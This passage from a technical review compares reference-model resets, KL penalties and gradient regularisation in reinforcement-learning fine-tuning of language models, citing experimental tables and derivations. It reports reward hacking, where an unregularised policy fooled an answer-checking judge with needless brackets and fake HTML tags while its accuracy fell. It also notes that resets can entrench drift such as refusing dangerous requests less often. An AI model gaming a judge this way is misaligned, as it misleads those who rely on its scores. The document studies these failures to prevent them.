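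Results from Zhang and Zhang indicate that the benefit depends on the training method. Their method, GGPO, uses an adjusted reward, r − β·log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, all answers to the same prompt have the same adjusted reward, so GGPO trains the policy to remove differences between them in this reward. An earlier method, AGRO, minimises the variance of the adjusted reward. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01 and measured average accuracy on five tests.

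| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

In GGPO and AGRO, a log-ratio of 100 nats cancels one point of reward at this β. A 1,000-token answer reaches that with an average of 0.1 nats per token, so the log-ratio to an old reference can easily outweigh the reward. A reset brings the log-ratio back to zero. Resets made no difference in GRPO, possibly because its KL penalty is a separate term and doesn't enter the advantages.

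This conflicts with the summarisation results, where resets did help GRPO. The difference may be due to the rewards, since Zhang and Zhang used a program that checks answers, whereas the summarisation policies could exploit a learned reward model. Most of Zhang and Zhang's figures, including GGPO's low score with a fixed reference, also come from a single training run.

### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit of resets by the shape of the reward around the finished policy. An optimum is sharp if a small change to the weights causes a large fall in reward, and flat if it doesn't. Their argument has three steps:

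1. Continued training after the reward has levelled off tends to move the weights towards flatter regions.
2. In a flat region, answers that are close to each other get similar scores.
3. The true quality of close answers should also be similar, so large differences between their scores are probably errors. A flatter optimum therefore has fewer such errors.

They also derive a minimum size for the resulting error:

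excess loss ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(d))²·P

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. P is the share of answer pairs that are close but have scores more than K apart, and d is the largest difference in true reward between close answers. If 10 per cent of pairs are close but have scores more than 3 points apart, and the true rewards of close answers differ by at most 0.5, the excess loss is at least 0.02.

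Measurements on the smaller Pythia model fit this account. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error all fell. Longer rounds generally gave better results but took more compute. This suggests that a developer should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising before resetting.

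The proof is further from practice because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model generates discrete tokens, and because it requires a measure of how close two answers are. Flatness also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reward model can be wrong in the same way over a whole region.

### Penalising the gradient instead

If flat optima are what matters, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation subtracts γ times the squared size of the gradient from the objective. To estimate this term's effect, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating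 the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time hardly mattered.

Ackermann and colleagues used this instead of the KL penalty in three settings: chat with a learned reward model, school mathematics with a rule that checks answers, and the same mathematics with a small language model as judge. The table shows win rates for chat and true accuracy for mathematics, all for 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

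| Method | Chat, reward model | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 21.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Resets | 27.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient regularisation | 29.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The judge had access to the correct answers but was still easy to fool. In similar runs with a smaller policy and no regularisation, the model learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised its scores while its accuracy fell.

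Gradient regularisation also helped with a rule-based reward on MATH, a set of harder problems, where accuracy was 57.6 per cent with it and 54.8 per cent without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent with regularisation, but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent without it.

The mathematics comparison may be unfair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β or γ for mathematics, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without any regularisation. They used the higher rate for gradient regularisation. For chat, they tuned the strength of both methods, so the chat comparison is more reliable.

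The chat experiments also weaken the case for resets. With a 3-billion-parameter model, resets reached 49.2 per cent, compared with 52.8 for an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2 for gradient regularisation. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three reward models, resets beat the KL penalty only with the most accurate one. If resets work by protecting against errors in the reward model, they should help most when the reward model is least accurate.

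### Fixed or moving comparison answers

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue against drawing comparison answers from the current policy. As the policy improves, its comparison answers improve too, so the same answer can earn a lower reward later in training. Answers from a fixed reference model keep the objective stationary, which should make training more stable.

The argument is theoretical, and GRPO weakens it. If every answer in a group faces the same stronger opponents, their rewards tend to fall together, and subtracting the group average removes the drop they share.

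The closest experimental evidence slightly favours fixed answers. With the larger reward model and a policy that reasons before answering, comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model gave better results on all five tests than comparing them with one another. The scores were 39.4 against 38.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.0 against 9.0 on Arena-Hard. However, the two methods differ in more than whether the comparison answers change during training, and the training may have been too short for the fixed answers to become too easy to beat.

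A fixed reference can also stay useful for longer if comparisons with it correct the reward instead of supplying it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this in simulations of lockdown policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and in a small grid world. They trained a policy on a flawed reward and used simulated human preferences to compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. They then learned a correction to the reward from these preferences and continued training on the corrected reward.

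The trained policies outperformed the reference in all four settings. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. A policy can therefore improve a lot with a weak, unchanging reference, at least in these simulations.

But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also construct a toy example in which progress stops. The policy beats the reference, and the corrected reward already ranks the two in the right order, so the comparison leads to no further correction. The policy never finds a better action that exists. This closely resembles the saturation of a win-rate reward, and a stronger reference could reveal the remaining error.

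Updating the opponent during training avoids that problem, but the win rate against it no longer measures overall progress. If each new policy beats its predecessor 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the tenth will beat the original 88 per cent of the time. But if the judge's preferences are cyclic, the tenth policy could lose to the original even though each policy beat the one before it.

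### Flaws that carry over

In theory, resets preserve the original model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. But real training rounds don't reach their exact optimum, and a reset makes the resulting errors permanent. Suppose two correct answers start in a ratio of 9 to 1 and training accidentally shifts it to 99 to 1. A KL penalty towards the original model would pull the ratio back towards 9 to 1, but after a reset, the penalty would hold it near 99 to 1.

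The same applies to changes that the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing dangerous requests less often. The penalty discourages such a change until the reset, and then discourages a return to the original behaviour.

Zhang and Zhang prove a lower limit on the final policy's reward when each round only approximates its optimum. With β and some other conditions held fixed, these errors reduce the guaranteed reward by an amount that grows with the square of the number of rounds, so longer runs need more accurate rounds to keep the same guarantee. This limit covers the worst case, and actual errors may build up more slowly.

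Resets can also turn a small bias into a large one in the other uses of a reference model. If a judge favours answers that are 20 per cent longer than the reference, and the policy learns to write them, ten rounds could make answers about six times as long as the original model's. With a claim-count ratio, resets can let the number of claims shrink. A policy that makes 90 per cent as many claims as its reference loses only a tenth of that reward, but after five such rounds it would make 59 per cent as many claims as the original. These are calculations, not experimental results, but they show why resets suit a claim-count ratio poorly, since the ratio is meant to preserve the original level of detail.

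### Keeping the original as a second reference

A developer can use a recent copy of the policy as the reference for training and keep the original model for checks. Before each reset, the program would measure the policy's KL divergence from the original on a fixed set of prompts and test important behaviours directly. If the policy failed, the developer could return to the previous checkpoint instead of making the flawed policy the new reference. The original model runs only during these checks, so it adds little compute.

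Ackermann and colleagues did part of this when they plotted gold scores against the KL divergence from the initial model, including for runs with resets. But they used the measurement to compare methods, not to decide whether to reset.

The original model could also take part in training through a second, weaker KL penalty:

reward − β₁·KL(π‖π_recent) − β₂·KL(π‖π_original)

The algebra for repeated rounds shows that the second penalty would restore an overall limit on how far the policy can move from the original model, though a small weight β₂ would make that limit loose. Each reset would still let the policy move further, but by smaller steps. If every round reached its optimum, the policy would approach the optimum of a single round with a penalty of weight β₂ for moving away from the original model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β₂ = 0.1, the odds between two answers could change by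 at most a factor of about 22,000, however many resets took place.

None of the reset studies described here trained with both penalties or made resets depend on a check against the original model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of resetting would remain with either safeguard. In the summarisation experiments, resets gave better summaries than a weaker penalty with the same theoretical optimum, which is some reason for optimism. A developer could test the combination by adding the second penalty to those experiments and measuring both the gold score and the behaviours that the reward leaves out.
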